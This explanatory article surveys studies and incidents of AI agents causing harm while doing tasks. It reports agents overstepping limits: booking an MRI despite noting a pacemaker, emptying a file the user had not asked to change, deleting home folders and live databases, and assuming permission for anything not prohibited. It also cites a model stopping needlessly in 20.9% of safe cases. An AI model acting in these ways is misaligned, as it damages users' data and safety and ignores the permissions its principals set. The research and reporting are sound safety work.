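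Claude Opus 5.5 made no harmful bookings but stopped without booking in 20.9% of the safe versions. At high effort, GPT-6.1 Sol made a harmful booking in 0.2% of runs, mainly because it looped until it ran out of steps.

The agents that did harm had nearly always opened the page with the fact about the person that made the action unsafe. When Zhou and colleagues showed models the same pages and asked whether to proceed, the models that reasoned before answering said to stop in 90% to 97% of the harmful cases. Most of the harmful bookings these models made as agents were ones they said to stop when asked. Some agents wrote down the conflict just before confirming, including one that noted an MRI scan would be dangerous for a patient with a pacemaker and then booked the scan.

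Agents that take a harmful action don't always recognize the harm when they act. Zhou and colleagues paused some runs of an earlier DeepSeek V4.1 build just before the final click and asked the model whether the action should go ahead. In harmful cases, it answered that the action should stop 29% to 45% of the time when the fact about the person came from the booking site's own record, but only 2% to 14% of the time when it had read the fact earlier in an email. In the email cases, the model seems to have stopped taking the fact into account. Agents ignored spending limits shown on screen even more often than safety limits, so the problem isn't specific to safety.

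Agents also stop at different points in different tests. *SEAM* reports that about half of the agents that stopped did so at the booking form. In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), another test with harmless instructions, almost all refusals came in the first two steps. An agent that checks only at the start can't catch a danger that appears later.

Coding agents can cause harm while completing a task correctly. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a request to add one file's contents to another with a script that can safely run more than once. An agent prevented the text from being added twice by emptying the first file, which the user hadn't asked it to change. Agents including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed 95% of the benchmark's 150 tasks, but only 37% without the specified harm. A weaker agent had already caused that harm in every task, so such harm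 is presumably much rarer in everyday work.

### Deleted folders and databases

In 2026, GPT-5.6 deleted users' home folders in "a handful" of cases, The Decoder reported. It was running with full access and without a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits the damage a program can do. According to OpenAI, the model was trying to change a setting called $HOME for temporary use and accidentally wiped the home folder. If so, the agent's mistake was probably about which folder it was deleting, not about what deletion does.

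OpenAI had also reported in its system card for GPT-5.6, a document about the model's abilities and risks, that the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions the user hadn't asked for, although this was still rare. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026), a blog post, quotes the card as saying that the model tended to assume it could do anything not clearly prohibited. The post puts the rate of destructive behaviour in OpenAI's simulations at 0.019%, compared with 0.003% for GPT-5.5. An agent with this tendency may know exactly what a command will do but wrongly assume it has permission to run it.

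Qu and colleagues briefly describe two other cases. In July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit destroyed more than 1,200 records. In 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor erased the live database of the company PocketOS, along with a backup on the same storage volume. The losses alone don't show whether either agent misunderstood what its command would do or knew and ran it anyway. To find out, investigators would need each agent's commands and what it had seen before running them. Its written reasoning would also help, but may not show what led to the action.

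An agent can also lose a safety instruction when a conversation grows too long for the model's context window, because the software may replace earlier parts with a summary. The survey of agent-safety tests by Li and colleagues describes cases in which the summary left out an instruction such as "confirm before acting", and the agent then took destructive actions.

Developers now train and test models to avoid destructive actions. OpenAI warns in its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, that a request like "clean the folder" can hide a dangerous command. During training, a simulated user made conflicting edits to the files, and OpenAI rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. Anthropic's models have improved on a test of destructive actions in live systems. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the company's results, gives failure rates of 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5,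 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic says its later Mythos 5 model still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions.

### Where software differs from a kitchen

A language model can learn the effects of computer commands more easily than those of kitchen tools. Recipes leave out what any cook can see, but manuals have to describe what a command deletes because users can't tell by looking at the command. Gaps in an agent's knowledge of what commands generally do are therefore harder to excuse.

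It is harder for software agents to know what a command will do on a particular computer than what it does in general. A robot can often see whether a jar has a lid, but a file's icon doesn't show whether another copy exists, and two databases can look identical when only one is live. An agent can usually check by searching a disk or reading a script, which takes seconds, but it can't search a backup drive that isn't connected.

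Software agents can also test an action before taking it. Zhou and colleagues recreated the moment before a booking by replaying the earlier steps in a fresh virtual machine. They did this 3,094 times, and the replay never departed from the original run. A coding agent could similarly try a risky command on a copy of the files. Agents can also undo many mistakes, though not a sent email or a completed payment. "Free up disk space" is hard to carry out reversibly because files in the trash still take up space. The agent has to either delete something permanently or move it to another disk.

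The actions available to a software agent differ most clearly from physical affordances when someone can change which actions are possible. A sign may keep visitors off a museum chair, but the chair still affords sitting. An administrator, however, can give an agent an account that can't delete backups, so the agent can't delete them even if it misunderstands the request.

An agent can also give itself new abilities. A robot can't add a sense of smell when somebody asks about an orange, but a software agent that lacks a document converter may be able to download or write one. Cheng and colleagues therefore used only tasks with a fixed set of tools. Without that restriction, a missing tool doesn't make a task impossible, but the agent still has to consider whether the user would want it to install new software.
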